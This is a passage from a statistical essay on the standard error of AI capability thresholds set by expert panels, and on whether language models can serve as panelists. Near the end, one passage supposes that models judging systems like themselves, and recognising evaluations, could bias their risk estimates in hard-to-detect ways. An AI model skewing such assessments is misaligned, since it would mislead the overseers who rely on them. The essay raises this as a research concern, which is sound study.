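$$SE_{threshold} \approx \frac{SE_{judgment}}{\text{slope}}$$

where the slope is the change in the estimated probability per minute of task difficulty. Near group A's threshold, an error of one percentage point moves the threshold by less than 3 minutes. Near group B's, where the estimates rise slowly, it moves the threshold by 17 minutes. A panel that sees little connection between a benchmark and real harm will therefore produce an unstable threshold on that benchmark, even if its members agree on every probability to within a point or two. An organiser can check for this before adopting a threshold by shifting all the estimates slightly and recalculating it.

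### Other explanations for the gap

Group discussion may not have caused the gap. Group B's two members already had the lowest estimates on task 1, before either group had discussed any task. Randomly splitting five people into groups of three and two would put the two lowest estimators in the smaller group one time in ten, so the organisers may have placed two sceptics together by chance. The gap was small on task 1, but there was little to disagree about, because nobody thought that a model limited to a 7-minute task would help an attacker much.

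The first estimates for later tasks were not independent, because the panelists had already heard one another's views on earlier tasks. Before discussing task 5, one member of group B credited earlier discussion for their view that they should think more about whether a task resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. The 32.5-point gap in the first estimates for task 5 therefore includes the effects of four earlier discussions. The usual advice to calculate the standard error from the first round works only for task 1 here.

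One member of group B, who left before the end, first estimated 75 per cent for task 1, the easiest, and then 30 after discussion, apparently correcting a misunderstanding. With this panelist included, discussion lowered group B's mean for the task from 41.8 to 27.0, more than twice the largest change in either group's mean among the five people who stayed. Discussion may therefore have removed one serious error and also strengthened two incompatible interpretations in the same workshop.

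Murray and colleagues had good reason to exclude the two people who misread the question, and confirmed the misreading in conversations after the workshop. The exclusions still make the result harder to generalise, because another panel would also include people who misread the question, and its organisers might not find out.

Panelists could interpret the question differently. They asked how well defended the company was, how skilled the average criminal group was at using AI, and how much time the group had. These details correspond to the definition of the borderline test taker in an examination, and panelists who fill them in differently are judging different things. Panelists also asked whether a model that "can solve" a task does so once or consistently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) later defined "can solve" as succeeding more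 than nine times out of ten. That figure plays the same role as the 67 per cent in the Bookmark method, and Baldwin and colleagues found that changing the Bookmark figure to 80 per cent changed the cut score substantially. None of the studies discussed here reports a similar comparison for these AI judgments.

Some features of the workshop would have affected both groups equally. All panelists saw the 25 per cent baseline, which probably kept their estimates for the easy tasks close together. They also judged the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Any resulting bias would leave the gap between the groups unchanged, so the results of a differently organised workshop could differ by more than that gap.

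Murray and colleagues note that group B agreed more closely than group A, and suggest that its estimates could serve as a conservative lower bound on how much AI helps. But close agreement between two people is not a reason to treat their estimate as a minimum. A third group might have included someone who thought the puzzles irrelevant and stayed at 25 per cent throughout. "Conservative" is also an odd description if the estimate is meant to protect the public, because using the lower estimate would let more capable models go without safeguards.

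The paper's summary pools the groups and estimates that models of the time raised the attacker's chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve everything in Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. The paper also highlights the disagreement between the groups and recommends more detailed scenarios, more time and more realistic tests. More realistic tests seem the most promising. More time would help panelists who had misread the material, but the groups disagreed about whether solving puzzles shows an ability to attack real companies, and more puzzles can't answer that.

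### A panel of nine on ransomware

The later study of cybersecurity risks used its own panel and a more thorough procedure. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They call the panel a convenience sample, so it doesn't meet the textbook formula's requirement of random selection. Because they also looked for people with experience of similar studies, some panelists may have taken part in the earlier workshop.

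The panel judged one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. It broke the risk into ten quantities, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the cost of recovery. For each quantity, panelists considered five levels of AI capability, for 50 estimates per round. Every estimate had four parts: a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the panelist's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Panelists worked alone in both rounds, with an online workshop in between. Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate that one such exercise takes each expert up to a month of part-time work, which helps explain why the other eight scenarios relied on simulated experts.

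The nine panelists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI model became more capable. This is partly a matter of scale, because probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent but the number of attackers has no such limit. A threshold based on expected harm would still reflect disagreement about attackers, costs and probabilities, because total harm is the product of all these factors.

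Murray and colleagues also checked whether panelists knew when their estimates were unusual. For each panelist, they correlated the width of the plausible range with the distance of the best guess from the panel's mean. A panelist who is far from everyone else has some reason to be less certain, and giving wider ranges in those cases would produce a high correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some panelists gave narrow ranges around unusual estimates. The researchers acknowledge that this measures consistency with the panel, not accuracy, since all nine panelists could be far from the truth.

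Two panelists' estimates resemble the inconsistencies that van der Linden looked for. One panelist gave an estimate only a third as high as the starting value without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate at all five capability levels, which could reflect inattention or a considered view that the tasks had no bearing on the quantity. Panelists' written reasons are useful in such cases because different explanations can produce the same numbers.

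The published uncertainty ranges do not measure the standard error of the panel's result. The researchers fitted a distribution to each panelist's answers, then repeatedly picked a panelist at random and drew values from that person's distributions. This produces a mixture of the nine sets of beliefs, whose variance for any one quantity is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{mixture} = \text{average of } \sigma_j^2 + \text{variance of } \mu_j$$

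where μ<sub>j</sub> is the mean of panelist *j*'s distribution and σ<sub>j</sub> is its standard deviation. Suppose each of nine panelists has a standard deviation of 15 points and their means have a standard deviation of 10. The mixture then has a standard deviation of about 18 points, but the textbook standard error of the panel's mean is 10/√9, or 3.3. Doubling the panel would reduce the 3.3 to 2.4 and leave the 18 roughly where it was.

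The mixture reasonably describes how uncertain an expert is about the risk. A developer needs the standard error to judge whether another nine experts would have set a different threshold, though a standard error estimated from a single panel leaves out the panel effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

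A small test of whether reviewers defer to the values they are shown gave a more encouraging result. Before the uplift estimates, an expert reviewed the starting values for each scenario. Murray, Barrett and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. In the 2009 experiment by Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, by contrast, panelists adjusted their ratings to fit false data as readily as accurate data. This may be because the reviewer saw written reasons, which could be wrong in recognisable ways, whereas the panelists saw only percentages, but one reviewer and three errors are too few to tell.

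Panels can be much larger, as in a 2026 Delphi study with 272 experts. (In a Delphi study, participants make estimates, see how others answered, and revise.) But adding panelists doesn't remove the errors they share. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors, 272 panelists would be worth about ten independent ones. A study of that size could instead randomly assign its experts to separate discussion groups. Twenty or more groups would give a far better estimate of the panel effect than the two in the 2025 workshop, and pooling the groups would still use everyone's answers.

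### Experts who take the test

A developer can also give experts the test and compare the model's score with theirs. OpenAI set one of its indicators at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. Those experts were not a standard-setting panel, because nobody asked them how capable a model would have to be to cause concern. Their scores measure their own performance, and the uncertainty comes from having tested only 12 people.

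That uncertainty is easy to calculate without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Imagine the score that exactly 80 per cent of all such experts would fall below. If the 12 are a random sample, each of them has an 80 per cent chance of scoring below it, so the number who do follows a binomial distribution. The chance that this number is between 7 and 11 is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{11} \binom{12}{k} 0.8^k\, 0.2^{12-k} \approx 0.91$$

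A 91 per cent confidence interval for the true 80th percentile therefore runs from the seventh-lowest of the 12 scores to the highest, so the threshold could plausibly lie anywhere from just above the median score to the top one. There is also a 7 per cent chance that all 12 experts scored below the true value.

High percentiles are harder to estimate than averages. If experts' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the 80th percentile from 12 experts is roughly 4 points, compared with 2.9 for their mean. Testing 48 experts would halve both errors. If the 12 came from a few similar laboratories, the true uncertainty about experts in general would be larger, as it would be for a panel recruited that way. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues asks developers to describe how they recruited the people in a human baseline, which would let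 readers judge this.

Using experts' measured scores to set a threshold avoids some of the problems of the 2025 workshop, because nobody has to imagine a criminal group or guess what a puzzle implies about real attacks. But someone still has to choose a percentile, and the scores don't determine which percentile marks a dangerous level of capability. In the example with a standard deviation of 10 points, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th would raise the threshold by 4.4 points, about one standard error. A model might be dangerous well below the threshold if it gave novices most of what an average expert knows. It might also be harmless above the threshold if the test left out the hardest practical steps.

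## Small panels of similar experts: how uncertain their threshold would be

Suppose a developer asks five cybersecurity specialists with similar careers to set a capability threshold, and adopts their average. No published study has examined exactly this kind of panel, so an estimate of its standard error has to draw on panels that resemble it in some respects. Part of the error comes from which five specialists happened to attend, and this part is easy to calculate. The rest comes from what the five have in common, and is harder to estimate and probably larger.

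### Which five experts attended

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic spread of cut scores for experts who judge alone. Ten teachers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates rated 120 items without discussing them. Their cut scores ranged from 59.2 to 81.2 per cent, with a mean of 69.1 and a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

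If panelists' cut scores are independent and normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average extends on either side by

$$t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *t* is a multiplier that depends on the size of the panel. It is 2.05 for 30 panelists but 2.78 for five, because five people give a poor estimate of their own standard deviation.

| Panelists | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width if the standard deviation is 7.4 points |
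|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 4.7 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 2.8 |

With five panelists like these teachers, the interval is about 18 points wide, but its width varies a lot by chance. For example, the second to sixth teachers in the published list happen to agree closely. Those five would have set a cut score of 65.7, with an interval from 62.7 to 68.7, which doesn't include the ten teachers' average of 69.1.

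### What the experts have in common

Those intervals assume that the panelists are drawn independently from everyone whose judgment should count, but five specialists from one field are not. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of five estimates the cut score only as precisely as 2.3 independent panelists would, and a panel of 15 only as precisely as 2.9. Adding more such specialists cannot raise that number above about 3.3.

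The 0.3 is an assumption, but data from real panels suggest it is reasonable. Park's variance components for the Korean medical examination imply a correlation of 29.9/(29.9 + 49.9), or 0.37, between two panelists from the same specialty. The paired mathematics panels for college and job training, which the organisers balanced by role and region, imply roughly 0.2. Both figures come from only a few groups, and neither concerns AI.

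The last column of the next table shows how often the usual 95 per cent interval would contain the average judgment of all the relevant fields, if the correlation is 0.3.

| Panelists | Effective number | Intervals that contain the right value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 81% |
| 9 | 2.6 | 67% |
| 12 | 2.8 | 61% |
| 15 | 2.9 | 56% |
| 30 | 3.1 | 41% |

Adding similar experts to a panel therefore improves the threshold slightly but makes the interval much more misleading. The panel of five has the least misleading interval only because that interval is so wide.

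Similar experts' ratings also tend to vary less. With Park's components, the standard deviation is 7.1 points for panelists from one specialty and 8.9 for panelists from all specialties. The standard error calculated from five panelists in one specialty would be 3.2, but the true figure is 6.3 when differences between specialties are included. If all five are surgeons, their ratings can't be used to estimate how surgeons differ from physicians.

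The same could easily happen with AI. Researchers who train on hacking puzzles might all take a solved puzzle as a sign of real skill, while people who respond to real break-ins might all discount it. The members of a panel from either field would agree closely, and its organiser would have no reason to suspect that another field would disagree.

### An examination compared with an AI threshold

How much this matters depends on the size of the shared error, and the two best comparisons give very different results. The first is a panel of five like the medical teachers, with an assumed correlation of 0.3. The second is a panel of five with the same spread as the 2025 AI workshop after discussion, and a shared error equal to the gap between the workshop's two groups, pooled over the five tasks.

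| | Standard deviation among panelists | Standard error the panel would report | Standard error with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination | 7.4 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| AI workshop | 3.5 | 1.6 | 14 |

The first row is in percentage points of the test score, and the second is in percentage points of an attacker's chance of success. On the examination, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of 1.8, which is already serious. If students' scores were normally distributed with the observed mean and spread, moving the cut score by 5.9 points either way would change the failure rate from 36 per cent to about 23 or 51. In the workshop, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of about nine.

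The estimate of 14 rests on only two groups, however, which is very weak support. Pooling the five tasks adds little information because the same five people made the estimates for all of them. With only one difference between two groups, the 95 per cent interval for the standard error runs from about 6 to beyond any value possible on a scale that ends at 100. Even 6 is four times the standard error the panel would report, so it is clearer that the panel would understate its error than by how much.

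The threshold itself is even less certain. At a limit of 35 per cent, the two groups' estimates implied thresholds of 25 and 278 minutes of human solving time. A 95 per cent interval calculated from these two values on a logarithmic scale runs from about a millisecond to about 700 years. Two groups are too few for a 95 per cent interval, but they are enough for a 50 per cent interval, which runs from 25 to 278 minutes. Each group is equally likely to fall above or below the median of all such groups, so two independent groups fall on opposite sides of it half the time.

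Murray and colleagues deliberately mixed professions within the groups, so the gap also does not measure a difference between professions. They caution that the groups are too small for statistically significant conclusions. Five specialists from a single field could share an additional error that this workshop was not set up to detect. But if two sceptics were in the same group by chance, 14 is too high for an ordinary panel.

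### When a uniform panel is the right one

An organiser might reply that some communities' judgments should not count. A surgical college that wants to know what surgeons require of a new surgeon does not need to ask physicians. The only relevant repetition is then another panel of surgeons, so the difference between specialties is not an error, and the standard error for five panelists is 3.2 rather than 6.3.

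A developer could make the same argument about AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both the domain and AI development, and that such people are rare. If only a few hundred people can judge whether a model would help an attacker, it seems odd to criticise a panel for choosing all its members from that group.

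The argument holds for questions of fact. But setting a capability threshold also means deciding how much risk is tolerable, and knowing how malware works gives specialists no special authority on that. The people who would bear the harm have at least as strong a claim to decide. An organiser could separate the two questions by asking specialists how likely an attack would be at each level of capability and letting a body that answers to the public decide how much risk to tolerate.

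Narrowing the community also does not remove the panel effect. Everyone at the 2025 workshop was there for their expertise in both cybersecurity and AI, and they still split into two camps. So even a developer with good reasons for a uniform panel needs more than one panel. The developer should also define the community before the panels meet, because afterwards it would be tempting to define it as whoever attended.

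### Separate panels, other fields and ranges

The right remedy depends on where the shared error comes from. Splitting 15 specialists into three panels that meet separately keeps one persuasive member from swaying all 15, but it doesn't correct a belief that they all brought with them. With Park's components, the cut score from 15 panelists in one specialty has a standard error of 5.8 when generalised over specialties, however the organiser divides the panelists.

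Recruiting from several fields reduces the effect of a belief shared within one specialty. Five panelists from five different specialties would have a standard error of 4.0. A panel from a single specialty could not match this at any size, because its standard error never falls below 5.5. The spread of the mixed panel's judgments would also give a more accurate estimate of its uncertainty, since it would include differences between specialties. This assumes that the five judge separately and that the cut score should represent all their fields. Like the simulated panels of mixed expertise, a mixed panel doesn't establish which field is right.

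Recruiting experts is hard. The ransomware study had to approach 43 to get nine. Jackson and colleagues report that some participants proposed forecasters, people with good records of predicting events in general, as partial substitutes. It is not known whether forecasters can estimate how much an AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. They might be worth including even if each is less accurate than a specialist, provided their mistakes differ from the specialists' mistakes.

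An organiser with several panels can also publish the range of their thresholds instead of an average. If the panels are independent, the chance that the range from the lowest to the highest contains the median of all such panels is

$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

where *k* is the number of panels. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives 50 per cent for two panels, 75 for three and 97 for six. A developer who wanted to be cautious could then require safeguards at the lowest threshold in the range. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that setting thresholds may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates of risk.

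The range of cut scores from five independent panelists would include the median of their population 94 per cent of the time. Panelists who have talked to one another are not independent, so the range within one panel is not a reliable measure of how uncertain its cut score is.

Six panels of three would need 18 experts, twice as many as the ransomware study could find. This shortage of experts is the main reason researchers have begun trying language models as panelists.

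### Language models as added panelists

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. They replaced the experts with a language model that played five professionals, including a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The personas made estimates with written reasons, a language model acting as mediator summarised the arguments, and the personas revised their estimates.

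Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on questions with known answers. The personas had to predict how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. The two most capable models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. These errors are small, but the personas were mostly interpolating from a table of similar results, and no such table exists for the harm a future model might cause. The personas were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

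When Lorenz and Fritz reran the 2025 workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5.0 points, much less than the 16.6 points between the two human groups. They count this as alignment with experts, but it could equally be described as agreement with group A. Adding these personas to the human panel would move the pooled threshold toward group A's, and the apparent gain in precision would come from adding five estimates to one side of an unresolved disagreement.

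Those five votes are also nearly identical. In a rerun of the ransomware study, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the figures were 0.5 and 4.4. If we treat the squares of these differences as variances, two personas on one model have a correlation of about 0.80 before mediation and 0.99 after it. Five personas are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent panelists before mediation and 1.0 after it. Replacing the five professionals with five identical forecasters changed the average estimates for the 2025 workshop by only 2 or 3 points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend first-round spread and disagreement between models as better signals of uncertainty than the final spread.

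The original ransomware study shows that members of a simulated panel can agree with each other and still differ widely from human experts. Murray and colleagues gave five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same questions as their nine human experts. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

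The personas also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did. The experts' distributions had heavier tails at higher levels of AI capability, which makes sense because nobody has yet observed such models in use, whereas the personas were about equally sure at every level. The personas sometimes estimated that a model that could solve a harder task would help attackers less, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too.

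A threshold based on these personas would therefore have a small standard error and would let more capable models go without safeguards than one based on the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low, though the nine experts' estimates may also have been too high. The difference can also go the other way. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to Claude Opus 4.1, it gave higher estimates than the experts for the number of attackers and attacks at the more capable levels. Fritz also co-wrote the original study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The choice of model thus acts like a panel effect, which cannot be detected with five personas on one model.

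Different models make a better panel than different personas. Kassab and colleagues had five models from different developers rate the same 120 examination items as the ten teachers. The models' average cut score was 68.9, and the teachers' was 69.1. After the same adjustment for measurement error, 52 of the 73 students passed under either cut score. The models' ratings also correlated somewhat more strongly with actual item difficulty (0.55) than the teachers' did (0.44).

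| | Ten teachers | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest cut score | 59.2 and 81.2 | 66.2 and 72.2 |
| Standard deviation | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Variance component for panelists | 52.6 | 7.1 |
| Standard error of the cut score | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Kassab and colleagues warn that the five models' standard error, though equivalent to that of 33 teachers, may overstate their precision, since the models may agree because of similar training data and designs. They ran each model only once, so they could not measure how much its judgments would vary between runs. Teachers and models also received the same data on the students' earlier grades, which could have pulled all 15 toward one answer.

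The match between the two averages is weaker evidence than it looks. Kassab and colleagues found no significant difference, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.9 points, but their test treats the items as a sample and the panelists as fixed. Allowing for the choice of panelists widens the interval to about −6 to 6. With standard errors of 2.3 and 1.3, two panels aiming at the same standard would set cut scores within 0.2 points of each other only about 6 per cent of the time, so luck or the shared grade data probably contributed to the match.

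### Whether the models' errors are independent

Researchers can measure shared errors directly when models answer questions with accepted answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

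More capable models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five smaller models, each with two prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right over 90 per cent of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

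These correlations describe errors across many small questions, whereas the correlation in a standard-setting panel describes errors over repetitions of one study. Part of the overlap could also come from questions that are hard for everyone, but Kohli, as well as Hossain and colleagues, checked for this and found that difficulty explained little of the overlap. The figures are a rough guide to how models would behave on a threshold, and two results from Lorenz and Fritz are consistent with this. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both estimated that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120 millimetres. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

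The other result is a misreading of the ransomware briefing, which said that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. When asked about the payment, four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, instead of $550,000. The two companies' models shared this mistake, but the human panel's estimates show no sign of it, which is some reason to think that models and experts could correct one another.

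Whether adding models to a panel helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate with the experts' errors, which nobody has measured for thresholds. The next table starts with five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 and gives every added panelist an equal vote. It assumes that models' errors are as large as experts', and that errors have a correlation of 0.80 between personas on one model and 0.56 between models from different companies.

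| Panel | No correlation between models and experts | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts alone | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| With five personas on one model | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| With three models from different companies | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The entries are effective numbers of panelists. If the models' errors are unrelated to the experts', three models add the equivalent of more than one independent expert. If the models have learned the field's views from its publications, their errors resemble those of another expert in the field, with a correlation of about 0.3, and they add almost nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, they make the threshold worse because they give the shared error more weight. In all these cases, the textbook standard error would probably fall, since there are more panelists and the models agree closely.

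More independence doesn't guarantee more accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that combining six leading models with five weaker ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of the three leading models from different companies.

Jackson and colleagues, who again include Murray, point out that models helping to set an AI threshold are judging systems like themselves, a further problem that an effective number would not reveal. As models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could be biased in ways that are hard to detect without outside data. Policymakers may also trust a panel of models less than a panel of people, even when it performs as well. Workshop participants were divided. Some were concerned about the lack of validation, but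 there was also a strong wish to test the method because human experts are so scarce. Jackson and colleagues favour combining models with human oversight, but note that the human estimates used to check the models are also uncertain, since groups of experts diverge.

Models can be useful even if their estimates don't count towards the threshold. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the ransom question explicitly, the misreading disappeared, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the experts' median. An organiser could test a briefing on several models before the experts see it, and fix whatever the models misread. Models can also repeat an exercise hundreds of times with different task orders or definitions of "can solve", which would show which choices are worth testing on human panels.

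The missing correlation can also be measured, at least for examinations. Kassab and colleagues have teachers' and models' ratings of the same 120 items, along with students' actual results. Comparing the two groups' errors item by item would show whether they misjudge the same questions. A similar comparison for AI would require experts and models to record estimates of how much a model helps with a set of tasks, and someone to measure the actual help afterwards.
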